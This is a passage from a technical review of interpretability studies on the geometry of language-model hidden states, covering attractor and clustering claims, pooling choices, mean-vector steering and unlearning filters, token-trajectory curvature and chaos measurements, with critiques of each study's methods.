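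If we set every entry of M to zero and let t be the topic's average, the map is still a contraction, and its error on each prompt is just that prompt's distance from the average. So a contraction can fit any tight cluster well.

A more serious problem is that a contraction has only one fixed point, and every starting point converges to it. The map fitted to Narnia would therefore carry a question about Python to the Narnia fixed point too. The real model sends the two questions to different places using the same layers. The fitted maps don't explain how it does this, because the researcher chooses which map to use according to the topic. A single map with several attractors cannot be a contraction.

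The fitted map would be more convincing if it could predict the end states of prompts left out of the fit. It would have to do so better than both the all-zero matrix and a map fitted after shuffling which starting state belongs to which end state. Chytas and Singh report no such test.

### Using the averages to block and steer

The averages are useful whether or not they are attractors. Chytas and Singh use them to filter responses on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns about all the authors, then must behave as if it had never learned about some of them while still answering other questions. Chytas and Singh store the layer-24 average for each author to be forgotten. When the model's state for a new response is too similar to a stored average, the filter replaces the response with a refusal.

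In the table, overlap measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces when asked about the forgotten authors, so lower is better. Utility measures how well it answers all other questions. ECO is a rival method that needs training and examples of what to keep, while the averages need neither.

| Authors to forget | Overlap, no method | Overlap, averages | Overlap, ECO | Utility, no method | Utility, averages | Utility, ECO |
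|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.67 | 0.48 | 3.32 | 62.67 | 62.67 | 62.57 |
| 10 | 97.67 | 10.33 | 7.62 | 62.67 | 61.20 | 62.57 |
| 20 | 97.67 | 19.54 | 6.94 | 62.67 | 61.34 | 62.35 |

The averages work best when the list has two authors and fall behind ECO as it grows. The filter intercepts the model's answers without removing any knowledge from the model. It only requires that questions about one author resemble one another more than they resemble other questions, and a repeated name might be enough for that.

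Chytas and Singh also used averages to change what a model writes. They averaged the layer-16 states of toxic sentences and subtracted that average from every token's state while the model rewrote toxic sentences. The toxicity score of the rewritten text dropped from 71.6 to 37.7, but the text also overlapped less with the reference wording. Because this is an intervention, it shows that the direction affects the output.

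Chytas and Singh describe steering as adding a pull λ(y − x) to the model's own motion, where x is the state, y is the target and λ is the strength. The researcher supplies this pull, and with a large enough λ it would draw the state close to y in almost any smooth system, including one with no attractor of its own. Successful steering therefore does not show that the model was already being drawn in that direction.

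### Clusters inside clusters

When Chytas and Singh combined English sentences from two translation datasets, one paired with Spanish and the other with Chinese, the sentences formed two clusters rather than a single region, which they attributed to a difference in style. Python programs also formed two clusters, one for object-oriented solutions (built around bundles of data and functions) and one for procedural solutions (written as a sequence of steps).

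This may reflect style, but the datasets may also differ in subject matter, sentence length and punctuation. Object-oriented Python uses words such as "class" and "self" that a procedural solution doesn't need, so the split may reflect vocabulary as much as style.

The splits also make a plain average risky. Chytas and Singh tried to make a model subtract 2 from a number without telling it to. They averaged hidden states from worked examples and added the average while the model processed a prompt of just a number and an arrow. On three-digit numbers, the model performed the right operation 19% of the time with the average over all examples and 43% with the average over three-digit examples. Even the average over two-digit examples worked better than the overall average, at 27%. The overall average seems to have landed between the clusters, at a point that corresponds to no real prompt. If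 poems and police reports about the same burglary form two clusters, the average of all texts about the burglary could have the same problem.

Chytas and Singh interpret these nested groups as a fractal because the arithmetic examples cluster by number of digits, then by operation, then by the amount added or subtracted. They acknowledge that they cannot characterise the structure analytically. Any set of examples organised into categories and subcategories could produce similar nested groups.

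### States can cluster without coming closer together

Chytas and Singh base their hypothesis on the claim that prompts on one topic are much closer together at the attractor layer than at the start. As with pushed states, whether this holds can depend on whether closeness is measured by distance or by angle. If two states grow from length 5 to length 50 while the angle between them shrinks from 10 degrees to 5, they are closer by angle but five times as far apart by distance.

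A purely angular measure can also mislead. Suppose each state has two coordinates, one for its topic and one for everything else. Two prompts about animals are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two about vehicles are at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). A layer multiplies the topic coordinate by 10 and leaves the other unchanged.

| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between prompts on the same topic | 6 | 6 |
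| Average distance between prompts on different topics | 4.2 | 20.4 |
| Cosine similarity of prompts on the same topic | −0.80 | 0.83 |

The layer sorts the prompts perfectly by topic without moving any two of them closer together. If someone shifts a state by 1 along the second coordinate, that shift remains 1, so the prompts cluster without any attraction.

The distinction affects how to read Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and followed each prompt's depth trajectory, generally with mean pooling. They measured five properties: the total length of the path, its curvature, the similarity of each layer's state to the next layer's, the stability of a state under small rewordings (such as "cat" and "a cat"), and a convergence index. The index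 at a given layer is

average distance to prompts outside the category − average distance within the category

The index was calculated after every hidden state was scaled to length 1. The categories were animals, vehicles and emotions, with ten prompts each. The index was close to zero in early layers and peaked in late ones.

| Model | Layers | Layers where the index peaked | Peak index | Peak with shuffled labels |
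|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 9–10 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 22 | 17–19 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 23–24 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Pandey and colleagues describe this as convergence into attractor-like regions. In the toy example, though, the same index rises from −0.58 to 1.38. The index rises both when animal inputs move closer together and when vehicle and emotion inputs move away from them, so reporting these two parts separately would be more informative.

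They ran four controls. Shuffling the category labels reduced the index almost to zero, so the index depends on the categories. They report that the effects also vanished in untrained models, which suggests that training creates them. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the steady rise with depth, but it would do that to almost any trend, and it cannot change the peak because the index at one layer does not depend on the others. They also redrew their plots with three projection methods, which checks the plots but not the numbers.

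The examples listed for these categories are single words, such as "cat", "sedan" and "grief". The result therefore concerns words with similar meanings, and provides little evidence about whether two differently worded messages reach the same region.

Pandey and colleagues measured curvature as the angle between successive steps from layer to layer. The angle averaged 41 to 48 degrees, depending on the model, for prompts that called for several steps of reasoning, and 15 to 18 degrees for simple variations on a word. They suggest that curvature tracks how much computation a task needs. It might also track a prompt's length or ending, since "Therefore A compared to C is" differs from "a small cat" in both.

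There is also reason to treat all these figures with caution, because the paper gives inconsistent numbers for a separate test with ambiguous words such as "bank". The text gives 5.6 as the factor by which the distance between the two senses grew in GPT-2, but the distances it lists, 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end, imply a factor of about 6.1. The caption of the corresponding plot gives a factor of 6.5 "in mock data". The code is public, so someone could settle the matter by rerunning it.

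### Fifteen documents about artificial agents

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, tested longer texts that express the same content in different words. The original text was a 609-word identity document, mostly in Russian, that described an AI agent called YAR, including its drives, its memory and the commands it can use. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases by hand and compared them with seven documents of similar length and format for other agents, including a financial analyst, a fitness coach and a language tutor. Vasilenko mean-pooled the hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

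| Average cosine distance | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Change, layer 8 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, among YAR documents | 0.0106 | 0.0121 | 0.0070 | −34% |
| Llama, from YAR to other agents | 0.0260 | 0.0329 | 0.0221 | −15% |
| Gemma, among YAR documents | 0.0035 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | −23% |
| Gemma, from YAR to other agents | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | 0.0075 | −30% |

At every layer, the YAR documents were much closer to one another than to the rest. The distances between them fell with depth, which Vasilenko interprets as progressive convergence, but their distances to the other agents' documents fell as well. In Llama, the distance between YAR documents dropped to 0.0070, about 22% below the 0.0090 expected if it had only followed that general trend, so this extra contraction is specific to them. In Gemma, the distances to other agents' documents fell by a larger percentage, so the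 YAR documents were slightly less tightly grouped, relative to the other documents, at layer 24 than at layer 8.

All of these distances are also small. Even documents about different agents have a cosine distance of only 0.0221, an angle of about 12 degrees. They share a language, format and length, which seems to account for most of what their averaged states contain. Vasilenko wrote three more control documents that copied YAR's section headings and command names exactly. In Llama at layer 24, this cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0182, closing about a quarter of the gap between the controls and the YAR documents. In Gemma at the same layer, it made no detectable difference.

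An 88-word summary of the YAR document did not end up in the same region as the full document, although the two are related in meaning. At layer 24 of Llama, the summary was 0.069 from the centre of the YAR documents, about three times the typical distance from that centre to a full document about somebody else. Random 88-word excerpts from the original were much farther away, averaging 0.359, so meaning had some effect, but length and format had more.

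#### How many observations are there?

The eight YAR documents form 28 pairs with each other and 56 with the other seven documents. Vasilenko's main test treats each pair as a separate observation and produces p-values as small as 10⁻³⁶, but the pairs are not independent. Each YAR document appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so one odd paraphrase would shift a quarter of those pairs.

One remedy is to shuffle whole documents between the groups and see how often the difference is as large as the real one. There are only 6,435 ways to choose eight documents out of 15, so the test can't produce a p-value below about 0.00016. The basic difference would very likely still be significant, since at layers 8 and 24 of Llama every pair of YAR documents was closer together than every mixed pair. But the result would still be based on one agent's document, so a small p-value wouldn't show that it holds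 for other agents.

Vasilenko also tested a second agent by paraphrasing the financial analyst's document seven times. Those paraphrases clustered too, with an average distance of 0.0084 at layer 24 of Llama, so Vasilenko concludes that this is a general property of paraphrases. The YAR documents clustered slightly more tightly, which Vasilenko attributes to their richer description of an identity. The YAR documents are also about four times as long, and averages over more tokens tend to vary less.

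Vasilenko is careful to claim only "attractor-like geometry", and leaves open whether the layers contract states towards a fixed point.

### The effect of pooling

The effect disappeared when Vasilenko used the last token's state instead of averaging the token states. In Llama at layer 8, the distance was 0.234 among the YAR documents and 0.238 between them and the other documents, and the later layers gave the same result. Cutting the documents to their first 512 or 256 tokens did not restore the effect, but with averaging, the effect remained after the same cuts.

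Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token's state mostly reflects what comes next in the text, while the identity is spread over the whole document. That is plausible, but the comparison put last-token pooling at a disadvantage, because a text cut at its 512th token can stop at any word, and two paraphrases will usually stop at different ones. A fairer test would add the same closing question to every document and record the state at the question's final token, where predicting the answer should draw on the preceding text.

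Other studies disagree about which kind of pooling is better, partly because they are looking for different things.

- *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) obtained better steering vectors for languages from averages than from last tokens. Nearly every word of a French text is evidence that it is French, so an average suits the purpose.
- *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found similar patterns with both methods in an informal check, but a weaker signal from the last token.
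- *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that last-token results can be unstable and vary from model to model, while averages gave much the same results as max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate.
- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the reverse when detecting concepts: scoring a text at its last token beat taking the highest score over all its tokens in every case. The researchers had learned the direction from last tokens, though, and they point out that it may simply not transfer to other positions.

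Chytas and Singh do not say how they pooled "the hidden state of a prompt," so their clusters are harder to compare with Vasilenko's.

Averaging a prompt's hidden states will make unrelated prompts look alike if the average includes the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's hidden state vector becomes extremely long after one particular layer, and from then on it points in almost the same direction whatever the input. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links these huge values, which usually occur at a marker that opens the text, to a compression of all the hidden states in the middle layers.

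How much this matters depends on prompt length. Suppose the first token's state has norm 500, while the others have norm 10 and point in one direction that depends on the prompt. For two unrelated ten-token prompts whose directions are at right angles, the averages have a cosine similarity of 0.97. For two unrelated 1,600-token documents, the similarity is about 0.001. Leaving the first token out of the average would remove this effect, and is especially important when prompts are short or differ in length.

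This raises another question about the convergence index of 0.41 that Pandey and colleagues report. GPT-2 does not normally add an opening marker, so the only token in a one-token prompt such as "cat" is the first token. If GPT-2 follows the same pattern, the hidden states of one-token prompts from every category should point in nearly the same direction in the later layers, which is hard to reconcile with that index.

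### Questions that share a region for other reasons

Last-token states can also cluster strongly, as Doimo, Serra and colleagues had already found in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. They identified clusters with an algorithm rather than a two-dimensional plot. The algorithm finds regions where hidden states are unusually dense, without the number of clusters being set in advance. They then measured how well the clusters matched the subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

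When Llama 3 8B was given only the question, the score stayed below 0.27. When five solved examples from the same subject preceded the question, the score reached 0.82 in the earliest layers. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the points came from one subject. Llama 3 70B reached 0.72 and Mistral 7B 0.63.

The benchmark reserves only five examples per subject for this purpose, so all the questions in a subject, such as chemistry, came after the same five examples. This shared text may explain much of the clustering, especially since the clustering appeared so early. Chytas and Singh report that ten different instructions about the same passage converge at layer 16, but shared text may also explain this result, because each prompt contains the whole passage.

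Closer to the output, the questions regrouped by answer letter. After Doimo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on questions of this kind, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions between layers 20 and 30. Within these clusters, over 90% of the questions shared an answer letter. A chemistry question and a history question could now be in the same region because the answer to both was B. This resembles the plateau experiments, where the stable regions seemed to follow the next token more closely than the meaning of the text.

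Inputs can thus share a region because they share a topic, some text, a format or an answer, and the grouping changes with depth. To isolate the effect of meaning, a researcher could compare how close "The dog chased the postman" is to two other sentences. "The postman chased the dog" has the same words but a different meaning, while "The postman fled from the dog" has a similar meaning but different wording. If layers group inputs by meaning, the pair with similar meanings should become closer in deeper layers, relative to the pair with the same words.

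### What it would take to show attraction

Testing how layers change mixed states could distinguish attraction from clustering. The toy layer that multiplies the topic coordinate by 10 would enlarge a mixture of 60% animal and 40% vehicle but keep its proportions the same. If the two topics had separate basins of attraction, the layers would turn that mixture into something close to pure animal, and a mixture of 40% animal and 60% vehicle into something close to pure vehicle.

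Janiak and colleagues mixed only the last token's states in this way. To test the idea of concept attractors, one could first use other prompts to define a Narnia region and a Star Wars region. One would then take a question about each world, with the same number of tokens, mix the states of all their tokens at an early layer, and follow the mixture through every later layer. Repeating this with two questions about the same world, or two with the same answer, would show whether the border between regions depends on the topic or the next token.

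Even a clear switch would show attraction only over the few dozen layers of an ordinary model. A looped model such as Huginn would allow a stricter test, because the prompts' fixed points can be compared without choosing a favourable layer. The loop itself would be bringing related meanings together if the fixed points for seven Narnia questions were much closer together than the embedded questions it receives, and if the same were not true of unrelated questions.

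## What path do hidden states take from token to token?

A token trajectory follows the hidden states at one layer from each token to the next, whereas the studies of clusters reduce each prompt to a single point. In trained models, the trajectory turns a little less sharply in the middle layers than in the first, especially when the text is predictable. Researchers have also looked for chaos in the trajectory, and for differences between legal, mathematical and repetitive text. Several of their findings look less striking when compared with a path through unrelated points.

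### How sharply the path turns

Let xₖ be the hidden state at token k in some layer. The step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|) )

An angle of 0 degrees means that the path continues straight ahead, and 180 degrees means that it doubles back. Researchers usually average the angle over a sentence. (Pandey and colleagues used the same angle for steps between layers.)

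For example, suppose four successive tokens have states (0, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 1). The steps are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, 0). The path turns by 45 degrees and then by 135, so its average curvature is 90 degrees.

Reference values help with reading the results. These hold in spaces with very many dimensions:

| Kind of path | Average turn |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° |
| Every step goes in a new random direction | 90° |
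| Every state is at a new random position | 120° |
| Back and forth between two points | 180° |

A path through unrelated hidden states would seem to zigzag, turning by about 120 degrees at each point. This is because random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle, and going from one side of such a triangle to the next takes a turn of about 120 degrees.

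### Trained models straighten the path slightly

The idea of straightening comes from research on vision. In 2019, Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system transforms video frames so that their path becomes straighter, which would let the brain predict the next frame by continuing the line. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) tested whether language models do something similar with words.

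They ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through five models of the GPT-2 family, with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, curvature fell by roughly 10 degrees on average from the first layer to the middle layers. It then rose for many sentences, perhaps because the last layers have to convert the states back into words. In an untrained GPT-2 XL, curvature did not change systematically across layers.

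Larger models straightened the path more. So did models trained on more data, up to a point. A 12-layer model trained on a million words barely straightened it, while models trained on 100 million and a billion words straightened it by about the same amount as each other.

Hosseini and Fedorenko also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven, always choosing the most probable token. The model's continuations had straighter paths than the human-written originals. They separately found that sentences with more predictable words had straighter paths in the middle layers, although the correlation was weak (at most about 0.2). The two results may reflect the same effect, since text made only of the model's most probable tokens is highly predictable to it.

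The paths are straighter only in relative terms. In both an early and a middle layer, the average curvature for individual sentences was mostly between about 100 and 130 degrees, so the typical path still turns partly back on itself at every token. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) describes the curvature in early layers as close to chance.

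### Continuing the line is a poor way to guess the next state

The usual explanation for straightening is that it lets a model predict the next state by linear extrapolation, which means repeating the last step. If all steps have length 1 and the path turns by an angle c, this prediction misses by 2 sin(c/2). Predicting that the state won't move misses by 1, so extrapolation is better only when the path turns by less than 60 degrees.

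At 110 degrees, repeating the last step misses by 1.64 step lengths. Going back by about a third of a step is better and misses by 0.94. At 120 degrees, the best rule is to go back by half a step, which misses by 0.87. So reducing the angle from 120 to 110 degrees would make the last step slightly less useful for predicting the next one.

This calculation treats all directions in the hidden state alike. The path could be much straighter in the few directions that matter for prediction, while the rest of the state changes sharply with each new word. King and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Lubana and colleagues (2025), who split each token's state into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new, and found that the predictable part follows a smooth path.

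*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) argues that the model does not make predictions by extending the recent path of its hidden states. At the layer that best predicts human reading effort, the direction of one step was almost unrelated to the direction of the next, so the model in effect computes each word's state afresh. The recent path still helped to predict how hard people find a word, because words that push the state off that path take more effort to read. The path can therefore carry information about the text even if the model never extrapolates from it.

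Hosseini and Fedorenko leave two explanations open. Learning to predict words may directly favour straight paths. It may instead favour tracking things that change slowly, such as the topic, and a state that changes slowly will have a smoother path.

The angle also varies within a text. According to *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), straightening and local intrinsic dimension are both greatest at the last word of a sentence, and the longest step comes just after it. Text with shorter sentences has more sentence endings per hundred tokens, so anyone comparing the curvature of a thriller with that of a statute would need to account for sentence length.

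### Straightening depends on the task

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the path also becomes straighter as a model learns from its prompt. They used the version of Gemma-2-27B without chat training. For each text, they subtracted the curvature in a later layer from the curvature in the first layer and called the difference straightening.

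In the 600 narrative passages tested first, straightening rose through the early layers and was greatest in layers 15 to 25. Shuffling the tokens within each passage removed most of the straightening, so it depends on word order and not just on which words occur.

#### A walk on a hidden grid

For a more controlled test, Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 common words at random on a 6 by 6 grid and wrote out random walks between neighbouring squares. A walk might begin "apple bird car bird milk". The input contained only the words of the walk, so the model had to infer which words were neighbours to predict the next word well.

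They then tested the model on five-word walks that had not appeared before. Near the start of the prompt, the model gave neighbours and non-neighbours similar scores. After nearly 1,000 tokens, it clearly favoured neighbours, and the path through the test words was straighter in the middle layers (by 0.75 standard deviations). The states also varied along fewer directions. Including the same test walk once earlier in the prompt did not change the straightening, so simple copying does not explain it.

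In a harder version, each square of a 4 by 4 grid stood for four related words, and the walk showed one of the four at random. Straightening increased again, even for pairs of words that had never been next to each other in the prompt, as long as their squares were neighbours.

Straightening rose almost exactly in line with the scores for valid neighbours (correlation 0.99). But that correlation comes from averages at only five prompt lengths, and two quantities that both rise steadily with length will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated.

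The grid results also have a simpler explanation than extrapolation. The next direction in a random walk is unpredictable, so continuing in a straight line wouldn't help. But the model may learn a map of the grid, with neighbouring words close together. From a square in the middle, the walk can go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, which are turns of 0, 90, 90 and 180 degrees, an average of 90. Before the model learns the grid, the words are roughly unrelated points, for which the average turn is 120 degrees. Learning the map could therefore straighten the path by up to 30 degrees without making the next direction any easier to guess.

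#### Examples and riddles

Straightening was less consistent when the prompt consisted of solved examples. In one task, the model saw pairs such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga" and then had to name the capital of another country. Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening separately for each part of an example, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

| Part of the prompt | Capitals, as examples accumulate | Riddles, from the first example to the eighth |
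|---|---|---|
| Question | Less straight after the first example, then level | No clear change |
| Fixed text before the answer, or list of choices | Straighter | Straighter |
| Answer | No clear change | Less straight |

The path became straighter in the repeated formatting but not in the answers. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, and that only some of these mechanisms straighten the path. Part of the difference may come from the measurement. Calculating an angle requires three successive states, so the curvature of a one-word answer depends on the tokens around it.

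This result affects comparisons of style because genres contain different amounts of fixed formatting. A contract with numbered clauses could have a straighter path than a poem just because its headings and stock phrases recur.

### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

King and colleagues looked for a link between the path and the model's uncertainty at individual tokens. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

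H = −Σ P log₂ P

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token. Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 3 bits when eight are.

In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper turns in the path went with greater uncertainty about the next token. Curvature was measured at each token as the average of the path's last three angles, and uncertainty as the entropy of the next prediction. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy. Even so, curvature was more closely related to entropy in these layers than the length of the states or of the steps. In Pythia, the correlation appeared after about 0.7% of the 300-billion-token training run, at the same time as the path began to straighten.

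They then changed the path directly by pushing one token's state at a middle layer by a fifth of the length of the next step, and recorded how the curvature and entropy changed. They did this 300 times per token for each of five kinds of push. Pushes in random directions, or along the main directions of variation in all texts, changed the curvature without reliably affecting the entropy. Pushes along the directions of the text's own recent steps did affect the entropy, and sharper turns made the model less certain. The effect was largest for pushes within the plane of the last two steps.

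This is the best evidence that the path's shape affects the output, because King and colleagues intervened on the states and also compared pushes that changed the curvature by similar amounts. But moving a state changes both the angle of the path and the vector that later layers process. A push that sharpens the latest turn moves the current state in the direction from the previous token's state to the state before that. This may mix in traces of an older token, which could make the model less certain regardless of the angle.

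In their last experiment, King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens, some with a penalty for curvature in layers 7 and 8, some with a reward for it, and some with neither. The penalty lowered entropy on all three test sets, and the reward raised it on two. The effects were small, and the researchers measured them only on sentences where both the penalty and the reward had shifted the curvature as intended.

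Straighter paths did not make these models noticeably better at predicting text. The penalty made them more confident, but prediction error was similar in all three groups. If straightening were a main cause of good prediction, more of it would probably have helped, though these models were small and already straightened the path without the penalty.

### Chaos, and the moment when two runs separate

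A chaotic system follows fixed rules, stays within bounds, and never settles into repetition. Tiny differences between two starting points also grow exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

Here d is the distance between the two runs and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means the runs separate. With an exponent of 0.1 per token, for example, the distance doubles about every seven tokens.

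Jaca and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They always took the most probable token, so the same input should give the same text. They ran the model once on the original prompt and once with a random change to the prompt's embeddings, about as small as the computer's rounding allowed, then compared the last-layer states of the two runs token by token.

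In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical text, and the distance between their states sometimes shrank. The distance then jumped when one token differed. Because it did not grow smoothly, exponential curves fitted the data poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not reliably estimate the Lyapunov exponent. They instead counted the tokens before the first difference.

A near tie between the two best tokens is enough to produce such a jump. If their scores are 8.0001 and 8.0000, a change of 0.0002 in one score can reverse their order, and from then on the model continues two different texts. The jump shows only that the output is sensitive at that token, whereas the exponent is meant to measure whether small differences in hidden states grow at every step.

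To test how the difference survives until a near tie occurs, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. When a token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With medium windows, they often never separated, because tokens common to both runs filled the window before any difference appeared, and the altered prompt dropped out of it. With large windows, the runs did separate, but later than with very small ones. So attention to the altered prompt carries the difference forward.

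#### Returning to earlier states

Jaca and colleagues also drew recurrence plots, which are square grids with a dot wherever the states at two tokens are close. The threshold for closeness is set so that a fixed share of all pairs, such as 3%, gets a dot. A diagonal line means that the states followed similar paths over two stretches of text. The plots looked mostly like noise in the first layer, but in the last layer they had many short diagonals of different lengths, as plots of known chaotic systems do.

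Short diagonals can also appear simply because texts return to earlier subjects and reuse phrases, and each return puts the states near where they were before. Plots of the same model reading human-written essays would help show how much of the pattern comes from the model's own generation.

The third measurement, the correlation dimension, depends on how fast the number of pairs of states within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. First-layer states behaved much like random vectors. Last-layer states each contain 1,536 numbers, but their correlation dimension was far lower. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a sign of low-dimensional chaos but warn against taking the value itself literally.

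Their count includes pairs of tokens that are close together in the text. If the hidden state changes gradually, many of these pairs will have similar states for that reason alone, and any smooth path looks one-dimensional at small scales. The comparison with the first layer doesn't rule out this effect, because first-layer states depend mostly on the current word and so change abruptly. A common precaution is to leave out pairs that are near each other in the text.

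#### What chaos can mean for a language model

A model that always takes the most probable token and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. Only finitely many texts can fill its window, so one of them must eventually recur. Everything after it then recurs too, so the output cycles.

This limit matters little in practice. The experiment's vocabulary of about 151,900 entries and window of 3,096 tokens allow around 10^16,000 possible windows, so a run could go on without repeating for longer than anyone will ever wait. Researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to small changes over the length of an answer, and Jaca and colleagues have good evidence that this one is.

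Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, so even two runs of the same prompt separate, and that separation doesn't measure sensitivity. A researcher could measure sensitivity by giving both runs the same sequence of random numbers and changing only the prompt. When Jaca and colleagues switched on random sampling, the low-dimensional pattern in the last layer broke down, while the first layer looked much the same. They conclude that randomness suppresses the chaotic behaviour.

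Sensitivity at near ties also limits what we can learn about style from a single pair of outputs. If a formal and a casual version of a question lead to different answers, the cause may be a near tie that changing one comma would also have tipped. Repeated runs with trivial changes to each version would give a baseline for how much the answers vary when the style stays the same.

### Law, mathematics, science and code

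*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared token trajectories across subjects, using last-layer hidden states from more than 25,000 worked answers by two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models classified US Supreme Court opinions, solved school mathematics problems, answered science questions and wrote short programs.

The main measure is the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variation. A second measure, alignment, is the average cosine similarity between each answer's displacement from start to end and the mean displacement for that subject. Alignment is 1 if every answer moves in the same direction.

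| Subject | Number of items | Directions, 8B | Directions, 70B | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 | 0.72 in 8B, 0.94 in 70B |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 | Moderate |
| Code | 164 | About 115 | About 94 | 0.46 to 0.63 |

Anderson concludes that larger models reorganise legal reasoning into a rigid, "crystalline" form, while mathematical and scientific reasoning stay "liquid". Code falls into separate clusters.

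The count of directions doesn't support this, because it uses only the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. It measures how the prompts differ from one another, which could depend on their length and vocabulary as much as on their subject.

The low figure for code partly reflects how few programs there were, since 164 points can vary along at most 163 directions. Three of the eight conditions gave exactly 501, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than a coincidence. If 501 is a ceiling, the apparent stability of mathematics may be an artefact, and the figure for law may have fallen further than it appears. The two models differ in release (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) as well as size.

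Alignment does depend on how the answer ends, but it may mostly reflect format. Every prompt ends with the same chat formatting, so the starting tokens are the same. The mathematics answers were supposed to end with the word "Final" and a number, while programs can end in many ways. If answers start and end with similar tokens, their displacements will be similar too, whatever happened in between.

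#### A zigzag in every subject

Anderson also reports that, for all subjects and both models, the average cosine between one step and the next was about −0.4. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and feed-forward layers push the state in opposite directions.

A cosine of −0.4 is an angle of about 114 degrees. Unrelated points would give −0.5, or 120 degrees, so these paths are slightly straighter than paths through unrelated points. The proposed cause also doesn't match the measurement, because attention and feed-forward steps alternate as one token moves up through the layers, whereas this angle compares different tokens at the same layer.

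The value is still a useful check on the idea that reasoning flows smoothly towards an answer, because last-layer states jump about from token to token almost as much as random points do. Any smooth drift must be in a small part of the state, or become visible only after averaging over many tokens. Jaca and colleagues likewise found that single states gave noisy distances, while averages over about 16 tokens gave clearer curves.

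Anderson trained a small network to predict the final hidden state of an answer from the first state and the first step. A second trained network then decoded the answer from the predicted state. On held-out legal problems, the decoded answer was correct 63.6% of the time, 10 percentage points above the baselines. The answer may be largely determined before the model writes its reasoning, or the opinion's subject may be easy to recognise from the prompt and the network may have learned to classify it, or both.

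### Reasoning, repetition and noise

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) tested GPT-2 medium in five conditions: explaining or planning something, repeating a word or phrase, writing with very random sampling, and two in which they had damaged its last layers. They ran each condition 15 times, generating 256 tokens per run.

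They treated 128 numbers from the hidden states as if they were signals from scalp electrodes. The first measurement, H, describes how long fluctuations persist. They added up each signal's deviations from its average and measured how fast the spread of the running total grows with the length of the text, in proportion to (length)^H. Doubling the length multiplies the spread by 1.41 when H = 0.5, which means no persistence, and by 1.62 when H = 0.7. The second measurement, metastability, is how much the signals drift in and out of step with one another, in rhythms that repeat about every 7 to 20 tokens.

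Ugail and Howard combined the two into one index, which was higher for reasoning than for any other condition. They stress that this has no bearing on whether the model has experiences.

The index scores an H of 0.7 highest because that value is typical of recordings from people who are awake, but there is no independent reason to think it is best for a transformer. Sampling was also less random for repetition than for reasoning, so the conditions differ in more than the task. GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, so it may not repeat "hello" 256 times when asked.

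Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20 to 23 but recorded blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Damage to a later block cannot affect earlier blocks while the model processes a given token. It can only change which token comes next, so the recorded differences must have come through the text that the damaged models wrote. The same may be true of much of the difference between reasoning and repetition. Running an intact model over all five sets of texts would test this.

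### Repetition loops

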